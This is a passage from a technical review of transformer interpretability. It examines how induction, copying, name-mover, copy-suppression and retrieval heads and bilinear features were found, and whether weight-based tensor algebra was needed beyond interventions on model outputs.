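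A stricter test replaces a head's inputs instead of its attention scores. In causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood, researchers hypothesize which inputs to a component matter, keep those inputs from the real text and take the rest from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as before. Redwood applied this to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, at tokens where induction tends to be useful. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the team measured how much of that increase went away when they kept the inputs each hypothesis specified.

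The first hypothesis was the textbook circuit. The query and the value of an induction head come straight from the token at their own position, and the key comes from the previous-token head. The team then allowed more and more inputs:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| The same tokens, also read through the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
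| The last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The true outputs of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the current token, as well | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

In every row, the last figure is close to the product of the other three, as we would expect if errors in the queries, keys and values have roughly independent effects. This also explains how a circuit can score fairly well when its parts are tested one at a time, yet restore only a third of the loss as a whole.

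The textbook account was weakest on the queries. Under that account, the query should depend only on the current token, but cutting off the first layer removed about half the effect. This is probably because several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token and add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream, and the induction heads have learned to use that copy along with the original. Such a connection enlarges the circuit without changing what it computes.

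The need for the last three tokens is a more interesting correction because it changes the rule that determines where the heads attend. They respond more strongly when a longer stretch of text matches. The previous-token head also has exceptions, such as often skipping an apostrophe to attend to the word before it. When the Redwood team added a crude rule for such cases to a more specific version of their hypothesis, the share restored rose from 86 to 89 per cent.

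These results did not overturn what the Anthropic team believed. Redwood had described the first experiment to some of the people who wrote the induction-heads paper and asked them to guess the outcome, and their guesses were roughly right. The 2021 paper had also mentioned longer matches.

### The path expansion without matrices

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* repeats much of this analysis with a simpler method, which keeps the path structure of the 2021 paper but drops the matrices. The two studies appear to use the same model, since the architecture, training data and head numbers all match, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

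Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the running sum. Written out in full, its output is

```
G(x) = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x
```

The input x occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. Now give each occurrence its own label:

```
G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀
```

If all four inputs are the same text, the output is unchanged. To test whether the path through both layers matters, one feeds an unrelated text into x₃ and the real text into the others. The layers can be any functions, including MLP layers, whereas the expansion in the 2021 paper needs them to be linear once the attention patterns are fixed. This method gives a percentage for how much a path matters but doesn't show what the path computes, which multiplying out the matrices along the path does by giving a table of which tokens match which.

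Redwood's researchers found the induction heads by looking at attention patterns, then measured how much of the heads' effect each set of paths explained. The textbook circuit explained 28.2 per cent. Reading the same tokens through the other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6 per cent, and matching up to three tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent. These figures are lower than Redwood's others partly because the measure is stricter. It covers every token of ordinary web text, and it treats a prediction that becomes too good as an error, as it does one that becomes too bad.

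To find out what was missing, the team marked the words on which the simplified model did worse. Many were names, such as "Newport", that had occurred earlier but after different words. One of the two induction heads, 1.5, was also "parroting", meaning that it attended to earlier words that are generally likely to recur, whatever came before them. Adding the paths for parroting raised the explained share to 73.5 per cent. Parroting is close to what copying heads do in one-layer models, so head 1.5 performed two of the functions that the 2021 paper describes.

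Here the interventions revealed parroting, which a label like "induction head" tends to obscure. Nobody would notice it on repeated random tokens, where no word is more likely to recur than another. Someone could in principle have seen it in the weights, as a preference in the QK circuit for certain source tokens regardless of the destination, but the team found it by reading highlighted text.

### What carries over to large models

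The detailed tests above all used two-layer models. In larger models, researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, then describe them with the two-head mechanism from the small models. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by a former Redwood researcher, argues that this move from a behavioural definition to a mechanistic one is unjustified, because the mechanism doesn't fully explain the heads even in two-layer models and nobody can infer how a head in layer 28 works from its response to random tokens.

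In GPT-2 small, for example, two of the name-mover heads score in the top tenth on both parts of the behavioural test, as do heads 5.5 and 6.9. All four are induction heads by that test, yet they have different roles in the name circuit, and some pass their output to others. The post suggests that heads which do complicated things on natural text may fall back on induction when the text is random, because nothing else is useful there.

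The test can also miss heads. In the discussion under the post, its author describes a causal alternative that replaces the distant part of a head's input with text from elsewhere and measures how much the model's loss rises. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant context by this measure but scored low for induction, and it was unclear what they were doing. Heads that pass the test can differ from one another. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) reports that when a token has occurred several times with different successors, the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B vary in which successors they attend to, and that the choice depends on the context.

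The post goes a little too far if it means that the mechanism is unknown in every model with more than two layers. In a twelve-layer model, Wang and colleagues traced previous-token heads into the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9. But this evidence covers only two heads on one family of sentences, and the other studies of large models described here did not trace the connection.

### Intervening while the model learns

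All of these experiments intervene on a finished model. Singh and colleagues also intervened during training to study why induction heads appear so suddenly, which the algebra of a finished network doesn't explain. They broke the circuit into steps, such as attending to the previous token, matching the query to the key and copying the label to the output. Then they trained the model again with some steps held at their correct values from the start, a technique they call clamping, and watched how it learned the rest.

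With nothing clamped, the loss stayed on a plateau and then fell sharply. Supplying perfect attention to the previous token left the loss curve largely unchanged. When the team supplied the whole matching operation, so the model only had to learn copying, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They tried other combinations and arrived at three parts: the previous-token head, the match and the copy. The model learns each part more or less smoothly on its own, but learning them together produces the sudden drop.

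Earlier researchers had concentrated on the match and tended to treat copying as easy. Singh and colleagues found that copying can be what slows the model's learning. With more characters, the model took longer to learn the match but not copying, while with more labels it took much longer to learn copying and the match was unaffected. Both changes delayed the induction heads, and the full model's loss curve alone would not have shown that the causes differed.

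The study relies on knowledge of the circuit throughout, since clamping a circuit's steps requires knowing what they are. A plain-English list of the steps would have been enough to design the experiments. The paper does use a tensor product, but in a different role from A ⊗ W. It appears in a toy problem that illustrates why parts that depend on each other learn suddenly. Three vectors a, b and c must together reproduce a target made of the products a_i b_j c_k. While all three are small, improving one barely helps, so learning is slow at first and then speeds up. With two of the vectors clamped to their final values, the third learns smoothly.

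## Were copying heads found by reading their outputs?

Copying is the last step of induction, but many heads copy without doing induction. Elhage and colleagues recognised copying heads from their weights, by reading the largest entries of each head's OV circuit. Researchers found most of the later kinds of copying head by running a model and looking at where a head attends, what it writes or what the model does worse without it. They usually looked at the weights afterwards, as a check.

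### The eigenvalue test and how it can fail

Each column of an OV circuit M = W_U W_OV W_E lists how attending to one token changes every logit. The diagonal entries are the effects of tokens on their own logits, so a copying head should have a strongly positive diagonal. Since M has billions of entries, the team wanted a single number to summarise it.

They chose a measure of copying based on eigenvalues. If Mv = λv and λ is positive, then v is a weighted combination of tokens that raises the logits of that same combination. The tokens might be all plural words, or all capitalisations of one word. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what the team had seen in the tables. Olsson and colleagues later used the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute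 values, which is 1 if all of them are positive.

Elhage and colleagues concede that a matrix can pass this test while some tokens lower their own logits. A two-token vocabulary is enough to show it:

```
M = [ -1  -4 ]
    [  2   5 ]
```

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the head gets the highest possible score. But the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2.

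This happens because the eigenvectors, (2, −1) for the eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) for the eigenvalue 3, are only about 18 degrees apart. The first token, (1, 0), is the first eigenvector minus the second. M leaves the first eigenvector unchanged and triples the second, so the result is (2, −1) − (3, −3) = (−1, 2). With perpendicular eigenvectors and positive eigenvalues, every token would raise its own logit.

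The eigenvalues always sum to the diagonal's total, here −1 + 5 = 4. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, but not that every token does. In a real head with 64-dimensional values, at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues summarise some 50,000 diagonal entries, so many tokens can be exceptions. The team also considered reading the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token is among the *k* tokens whose probability it raises most. Either would reveal the first token in the example as an exception. In their models, all these measures gave consistent results.

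What should count as copying is also unclear. In slightly larger models, the team often saw heads that carry a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. These heads copy grammatical information but not individual tokens.

*ReDeEP* (2024), a study of hallucination in models that answer from retrieved documents, replaces the share of positive eigenvalues with an estimate based on the trace, on the grounds that eigenvalues take a lot of computation in large models. The trace is a poor guide to that share because one large positive eigenvalue can outweigh many small negative ones. The heavy computation is also avoidable, since the reordering shortcut that caused the bug in the composition score does work for eigenvalues.

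### Name movers

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find three name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average, these heads gave 59 per cent of their attention to the right name. The team then plotted each head's attention to a name against how far its output pointed towards that name's logit, and the correlation was above 0.81. Up to this point, they had only run the model and read the heads' outputs.

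To check that the heads copy names in general, the team computed a copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, then apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding.
3. Count how often the name itself is among the five highest logits.

All three name movers scored above 95 per cent, while the average head scored below 20 per cent. This score is close to the top-*k* count that Elhage and colleagues had considered, but it covers only names.

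Computing the score involves multiplying by the OV matrix, so under the strict rule used here it is only partly formalism-free. The rule is a little harsh in this case because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the calculation simulates a head that attends perfectly to the name. Forcing the head's attention onto the name and running it would give the same number, since the head applies W_V and then W_O anyway. In a one-layer model without MLPs, doing this for every token in the vocabulary would give the whole OV circuit, one column at a time. Multiplying the matrices is much less work, but for this purpose it gives no information that couldn't be obtained by reading outputs.

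The name movers, like the rest of the name circuit, count as an informed discovery. Other researchers have since reused the score. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) adapts it to look for any chosen keyword among the top five logits, so it can be used to test whether a head turns a number into the next one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the original score to follow name movers through training.

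When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names shrank by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over, and the team identified eight of them as backups.

### A head that suppresses copies

The same search found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the score of the right name. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the OV matrix, these heads had a copy score of 98 per cent, against 12 per cent for an average head. The team guessed that the heads make the model less confident, which limits its loss when it predicts wrongly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and gave a more specific explanation.

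Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because words that have appeared once tend to recur. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

The team first looked for this pattern in the head's behaviour. They took the 5 per cent of predictions on which removing the head had the largest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model, and examined a sample. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

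- A token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head acted, according to the logit lens.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty per cent of the sampled cases met all three. None of these conditions requires multiplying out a weight matrix.

McDougall and colleagues then used the weights to compute the head's OV circuit, with the first MLP layer included in the embedding. They found that for 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, a token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most. When they read the head's outputs on real text where it attended strongly to a token, the figure was 78.2 per cent, close to the result from the weights.

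For the QK circuit, the team used the direction that predicts a token as the query and the embedded token as the key. In 95.7 per cent of cases, the best match was the token itself. The match was much weaker when the team used embedded tokens on both sides, which suggests that the result doesn't come only from GPT-2 using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. When the team deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

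Removing the head's direct effect made the slightly overconfident model slightly underconfident. Copy suppression also helps explain why removing the name movers did so little damage. Once nothing copies "Mary", the two negative heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39 per cent of the compensation.

McDougall and colleagues knew of both the name circuit and the "anti-induction" heads that Olsson and colleagues had reported. Cody Rushing, one of the three lead researchers, identified copy suppression independently of the other two while studying backup behaviour. Because they worked on the same project and drew on the same literature, this is weak evidence about whether the notation was needed. The behavioural work gets the grade "informed" and the mechanism gets "algebra-assisted".

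The behavioural sample covers cases where the head mattered most, and the weights extended the analysis to the whole vocabulary through the OV and QK circuits. The team also used the weights to search for heads. When they ran the QK calculation on every head in GPT-2 medium, the two that stood out were among the three that most strongly opposed the right name.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for copying in models that read long documents. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked the model a question that could be answered only from that sentence. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

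A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which the head's strongest attention falls on the token in the needle as the model generates it. The team averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Depending on the model, about 3 to 6 per cent of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero.

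When the top 50 of these heads were masked, about 5 per cent of all heads, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking random heads did much less harm. With only some of these heads masked, the model could still give part of the answer, such as the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, it confidently recommended something else, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking also made the model worse at problems that it solved by writing out its reasoning, but not when it answered directly from what it had learned in training.

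The score uses attention weights and the model's output, but no OV matrix. Of the scores here, it relies least on the formalism, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same rule. But it doesn't measure what the head itself writes, so a head could attend to "sandwich" and get credit even though a different head supplied the word. The masking experiment addresses this problem for the heads as a group but not for each one. The score also misses heads that find the right passage without copying it word for word, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out.

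Wu and colleagues also knew of earlier work on copying. They name induction heads and CopyNet as inspirations. CopyNet is a 2016 network, predating the transformer, whose designers built in an attention mechanism for copying words from the input to the output. The idea that attention can copy is therefore five years older than the algebra. Researchers had yet to discover that transformers learn to copy without anyone building it in.

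### Is copying spread over many heads?

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, for copying. They used a score from Olsson and colleagues that is based on each head's outputs. They ran random tokens through the head, converted its output to logits and measured how much of the total boost went to the token the head attended to most. They also ranked the heads by their importance for 14 language tasks, then removed them one by one, starting with the least important, and added up the copying scores of those that remained.

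The total for prefix matching, the attention half of induction, stayed mostly intact until 20 per cent of the heads had been removed and fell steeply after 40 per cent. The total for copying fell from the start, so heads that hardly matter for the tasks can evidently still copy.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, conclude from this result that nearly all heads share in copying, so they identify induction heads by prefix matching alone. But they mistakenly say that Bansal and colleagues removed heads in ascending order of copying score. A steady fall from the first heads onwards would mean that nearly all heads copy about equally if they had been removed in that order, but not necessarily in the order Bansal and colleagues actually used. With their order, the total would fall just as steadily if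 a tenth of the heads did all the copying and were scattered at random through the ranking.

The map of scores in OPT-66B is better evidence. More heads score high on copying than on prefix matching, and the vast majority of the heads with high copying scores are in layer 41 or above. Copying seems to be more common than prefix matching, but Doan and colleagues make a stronger claim than that.

Their attention-based score does pick out heads that matter. Removing the three highest-scoring of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads lowered the model's recall of simple letter patterns by at least 75 percentage points. Some of that drop may be general damage, since removing more heads led to broken outputs. They did not repeat the test with heads ranked by copying, so their experiment can't show which score is better.

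The answer may also depend on the model. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studies how small models copy a number from their written working into the final answer. In Llama, the heads involved were concentrated in layers 10 to 15. In Qwen they were spread out, and performance collapsed only after the researchers removed 14 or 15 heads. In Gemma, setting one head's output to zero reduced performance by 19.4 percentage points, but when the researchers substituted average outputs, several heads appeared to share the copying.

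### Do the scores agree on the same heads?

Tests based on a head's weights, its outputs and its ablation measure different things, so their scores can disagree without any of them being wrong. Several studies compare two measures, but nobody seems to have reported an eigenvalue test, an output-based score and an ablation together for the same heads.

Olsson and colleagues found that weights and outputs agree fairly well in their small attention-only models. But their output-based score was anomalously low for some heads that matched prefixes on real text, because they forgot to put a start-of-sequence token at the front of the test texts.

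Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored heads for 20 operations in six language models without running the models. Their estimates correlated with the heads' outputs when the models did run, and interventions linked the estimates to the models' predictions. They also found heads for some operations that earlier studies had overlooked. This is the best evidence that studying weights can do more than confirm what was already found from outputs. Weights don't depend on the text, so studying them can also find heads that are inactive on the texts chosen for a search through outputs.

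A head's output may decode as copying without driving the model's behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes this point about heads that write towards a repeated name. Such a head might carry the name from the position it attends to, or merely register that something has repeated. To distinguish the two, the researchers replaced the value vector at the name's first occurrence with one for a different name and left the rest of the text unchanged. If the head copies, its effect should shift to the substituted name. They base their claim that the heads copy on interventions like this one, and treat the decoded outputs as supporting evidence.

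Heads with high output scores often have large causal effects, but the two rankings differ. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares the copying scores of heads in Gemma 4 31B on English text with how much removing heads affects the model's performance on a task of copying binary digits. The most important head for the task ranked 19th of 192 by copying score on text, and the second most important ranked 4th.

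Attention scores are a less reliable guide to which heads the model depends on. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models, but removing the highest-scoring head clearly affected copying in only three of them. Other heads that can also copy could explain much of this, since the experiment removed one head at a time. Attention patterns and intervention results agree better when researchers compare groups of heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) started from circuits found by intervention on a copying task. Previous-token heads were over-represented among the heads that recurred across these circuits, and so were induction heads in the three largest models. Heads with the induction pattern also had higher K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than neighbouring heads did.

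Causal scores can also be wrong if researchers don't remove exactly one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of removing a head, for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task, and treats only the first as correct. The first sets the head's own block of 64 numbers to zero before the output matrix acts. The second sets 64 of the 768 output coordinates to zero afterward. All the heads' contributions overlap in those coordinates, so this removes a small part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's. Removing a head correctly therefore requires knowing how the output matrix splits into one block per head. This split is part of the algebraic decomposition, although using it doesn't require multiplying W_O by W_V.

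## Have bilinear features been found without writing down a tensor?

Attention scores are products of two linear functions of the input, but an ordinary MLP layer applies a nonlinear function and has no such simple form. A bilinear layer is an MLP that multiplies pairs of linear functions of its input. Its weights form a tensor with three indices, and researchers have found interpretable features by decomposing it. The tensor seems more useful here than ⊗ does in the formula for an attention head, so bilinear layers are a harder test of the view that people can do without tensors.

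### A layer made of products

Most current language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two linear readings of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Leaving out that function gives a bilinear layer:

```
g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)
```

A bilinear layer multiplies two vectors entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Lee Sharkey with suggesting, in 2023, that such layers would be easier to interpret. They also perform nearly as well as SwiGLU, the usual gated layer. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer language models on simple stories. With equal training time, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model reached 1.336. With equal data, the losses were 1.337 and 1.321.

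Each output of the layer is a product of two sums. With w_a and v_a for row a of W and V, multiplying out gives

```
g_a(x) = (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ai v_aj x_i x_j
```

The coefficient w_ai v_aj has one index for the output and two for the inputs, so the coefficients together form a third-order tensor. One rarely needs all of it. Suppose we want to know what makes an image model answer "5". The score for "5" is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, with some weights u_a. Adding up the slices of the tensor with the same weights leaves an ordinary matrix:

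```
Q_ij = Σ_a u_a w_ai v_aj          score = xᵀ Q x
```

Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, only the sum Q_ij + Q_ji affects the score, and we can replace Q with the average of itself and its transpose. The result is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_k and perpendicular eigenvectors e_k, which split the score into separate terms:

```
score = Σ_k λ_k (e_k · x)²
```

Each term measures how well the input matches one pattern, and the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether a match raises or lowers the score. The match is squared, so an input that matches the exact opposite of the pattern counts just as much. The eigenvalue test for copying can miss tokens that lower their own logits when the eigenvectors are nearly parallel, but that problem doesn't arise here because the eigenvectors are perpendicular.

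The smallest case has two inputs and one output, f = x₁x₂, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1):

```
w vᵀ = [ 0  1 ]        Q = [ 0  ½ ]
       [ 0  0 ]            [ ½  0 ]
```

The eigenvalues of Q are ½, for the direction (1, 1), and −½, for (1, −1). Written out, this says

```
x₁x₂ = ¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)²
```

When both inputs are 1, the terms are 1 and 0. When only one input is 1, both terms are ¼ and cancel. A layer that checks whether two things are present together therefore shows up as two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign.

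### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues found such a pair in a six-layer language model with 33 million parameters. To get output directions that meant something, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, with only a few (here 30) active at once. One output feature was active on words such as "not" and "never" and raised the scores of positive words such as "good". In its matrix Q, the largest entries paired features for negation with features that predict negative words. Neither kind of feature had much effect alone. If the story so far suggests "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer pushes the prediction towards "good".

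Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone matches both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel out. Adding a negation feature makes the input match the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue more closely, as in x₁x₂. An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation, and 0.76 on inputs where that feature was active.

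Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also checked how many features a few eigenvectors can describe, in this model and in two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. In one of the larger models, training the autoencoder sixteen times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. These are only correlations, so the evidence for the language circuit is weaker than a patching experiment would provide.

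The team did intervene on image models. In models that classify handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, such as the top bar of a 5. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Without running the model, the team then turned eigenvectors into faint masks, which they laid over test images. The masks made the model misread images as a chosen digit more often than shuffled versions did.

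Later studies extended the method in two ways. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) stacks several bilinear layers and decomposes them together, so far only in small models. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and make the autoencoder bilinear. Each feature is then a quadratic function of the activations, so it can cover a curved or clustered region instead of a single direction. They applied this to the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. One feature they found is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on other uses of "for".

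When Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in how strongly they favoured sparse features, the individual features agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, but the space the features spanned agreed by more than 90 per cent at similar levels of sparsity. If two runs of one tensor method produce different individual features, an ablation study shouldn't have to reproduce them one by one. A fair comparison would test whether both methods find the same small set of directions. Dooms and colleagues leave ablating their features to future work, so nobody has yet made this comparison for Qwen.

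### What ablation shows about a product

Removing one input at a time is a confusing way to measure how much each input contributes to a product. For example, f = x₁x₂ equals 1 at (1, 1). Setting either input to zero removes the whole output, so the two effects add up to 2, twice the actual output.

One might take the excess as a sign of an interaction, but it isn't a reliable one. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 also gives 1 at (1, 1) and 0 when either input is missing, yet it contains no product. The two functions differ only when both inputs are missing, so we need a fourth run:

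```
f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

for x₁x₂:         1 − 0 − 0 + 0    = 1
for x₁ + x₂ − 1:  1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0
```

The four runs measure how much the effect of one input depends on the other. In a bilinear layer, this interaction between inputs i and j is exactly 2 Q_ij x_i x_j, whatever the other inputs are. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Q₁₂ is ½, so the interaction is 2 × ½ = 1. Anyone who can switch features on and off could therefore recover the off-diagonal entries of Q without looking at the weights.

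The obstacle to measuring interactions by intervention is the number of pairs. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, all of which Q contains after a single weighted sum. But if only 30 features are active on a given word, they form just 435 pairs. Testing them takes 466 runs of one layer, with one run for the intact input, 30 for removing single features and 435 for removing pairs. The test would miss pairs that never occur together in the tested texts, but those pairs don't affect what the model does on those texts.

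Ablation is less suited to images. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and no single pair means much. The strokes appear only when the pairs are combined into patterns, and eigendecomposition is the standard way to combine them.

### A puzzle solved first without the tensor

One result in the 2024 paper has an earlier counterpart that was found without tensor notation. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a challenge to work out the secret rule that a small image network had learned for sorting handwritten digits into two classes. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn describe their answer in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*. They plotted the activations of the network's last hidden layer in two dimensions and saw a V shape. They then generated images that strongly activated each neuron, and these resembled either a "1" or its photographic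 negative. An image belonged to class 1 if it was very similar to a particular "1" or its negative, and to class 0 otherwise.

Their version of the rule computes one number s, the dot product of the image with the target minus grey, and assigns class 0 when s is between −17,305 and −7,762. This is the same as putting an image in class 1 when

```
(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²
```

This rule takes a linear reading, shifts it, squares it and compares the result with a threshold. It is a bilinear feature with a single eigenvector, although nobody involved described it that way. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of images. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn identified 48 neurons that detect the "1" and 31 that detect its negative. Suppressing either group reduced performance to chance on the images that group was supposed to handle and barely affected performance on the others.

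Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task. Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the eigenvector was a picture of the target. They point out that the earlier solution needed the data, a hint and several non-obvious steps, whereas they could read the rule from the weights. The comparison favors the tensor method a little, because they knew the answer beforehand and their method does not work on the original network, which isn't bilinear. The two networks also compute the rule differently, since the original uses two groups of detectors and the bilinear model squares one reading. Still, Pearce and colleagues used the tensor method to rediscover what plots and ablations had already found.

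### Products of queries and keys

Every transformer has attention, so researchers have had many models in which to study query–key products. Several found such products by intervention before anyone decomposed the attention heads involved.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lists and asked it to pick out, say, the fruit. Some heads attended from the end of the question to the matching item. The team saved such a head's query vector from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted it into a prompt asking for a vehicle from a different list. The head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the new list.

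This experiment amounts to a four-run test. With the vehicle query, the vehicle's score is higher than the fruit's. With the fruit query and the same keys, the fruit's score is higher. In symbols, with capitals for queries and small letters for keys,

```
score(F,f) − score(F,v) − score(V,f) + score(V,v) > 0
```

This expression would be zero if the head's score were a sum of a query term and a key term, so the head must multiply something in the query by something in the key. Sharma and colleagues showed this without multiplying out W_QK. When they patched the queries of all their selected heads, the model chose the intended item 86 per cent of the time for object categories and 84 per cent for professions, but only 4 per cent for rhyming words.

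Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used patching to study how models keep track of which things belong together. One text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about Tim. A second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about Ann. The team copied the model's state at the end of the second text into the first. If that state encodes "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to "pie", the answer should be "pie". They found all three mechanisms in nine models. In a test with lists of 20 groups of three items each, position alone explained only about 20 per cent of one model's behaviour in the middle of the list. A simple model that combined the three mechanisms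 had 95 per cent agreement with the distribution of the language model's answers.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) decomposed the same products in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They collected a head's queries q and keys k from many prompts, averaged the matrix q kᵀ over cases where the two matched in some respect, such as position in the list, and subtracted the average over cases where they didn't. The number of large singular values in the difference gives the number of dimensions the head uses for that match. In Llama 3.1-8B, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues had also studied, the order of the pairs took up two or three dimensions and the identity of the item took up nine or ten. Each category in the filtering task took up one.

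Lee and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had demonstrated the mechanisms and that their own contribution was locating them. Their method requires knowing which feature to look for. It is a mixed case on the grades used here because q kᵀ is a tensor product of two vectors, but the team computed it from activations and never multiplied the head's weight matrices together. The method let them estimate how much of each attention score the known features explain, which patching had not given them. Swapping the components for both order and identity moved most of a head's attention to the wrong item, but some of the score remained unexplained.

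### Letting the decomposition choose the pairs

The case that a decomposition is necessary is stronger if it finds products that nobody suspected. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) looked for such products in GPT-2 small. Its method learns 2,400 features for the queries of a layer and 2,400 for the keys, which makes about 69 million possible combinations over 12 heads. A second round of training removes every combination that isn't needed to reproduce the attention patterns, which left between 25,000 and 51,000.

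As a check, the researchers looked at heads 10.0 and 10.7, which earlier patching work had identified as a name mover and a copy-suppressing head. The most active combination in both heads involved a key feature for names, so the decomposition again recovered something already known. Several distinct query features, including one for titles that precede a name, led to the same key feature. This suggested a new possible explanation for why GPT-2 has several name movers, which is that each one handles different contexts. One randomly chosen combination linked prompts to subscribe or follow with words about the content offered, but many others made no sense to the researchers.

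A matrix of feature interactions shows what an attention head would do with each pair of features, but its largest entries aren't necessarily the most important. Two features may have a large entry but never occur in the same text, in which case the entry has no effect. Finding the pairs that matter therefore also requires examining text.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the same idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's deployed models. A sparse autoencoder writes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Because the attention score is bilinear, it splits into one term for each pair:

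```
score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_mᵀ W_QK h_n)  +  terms for biases and errors
```

Here f_m and h_n are feature directions at the query and key positions, and a_m and b_n are their strengths. The team lists the terms by size and reads the top ones. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had earlier computed such terms for heads in the name circuit, which patching had already located.

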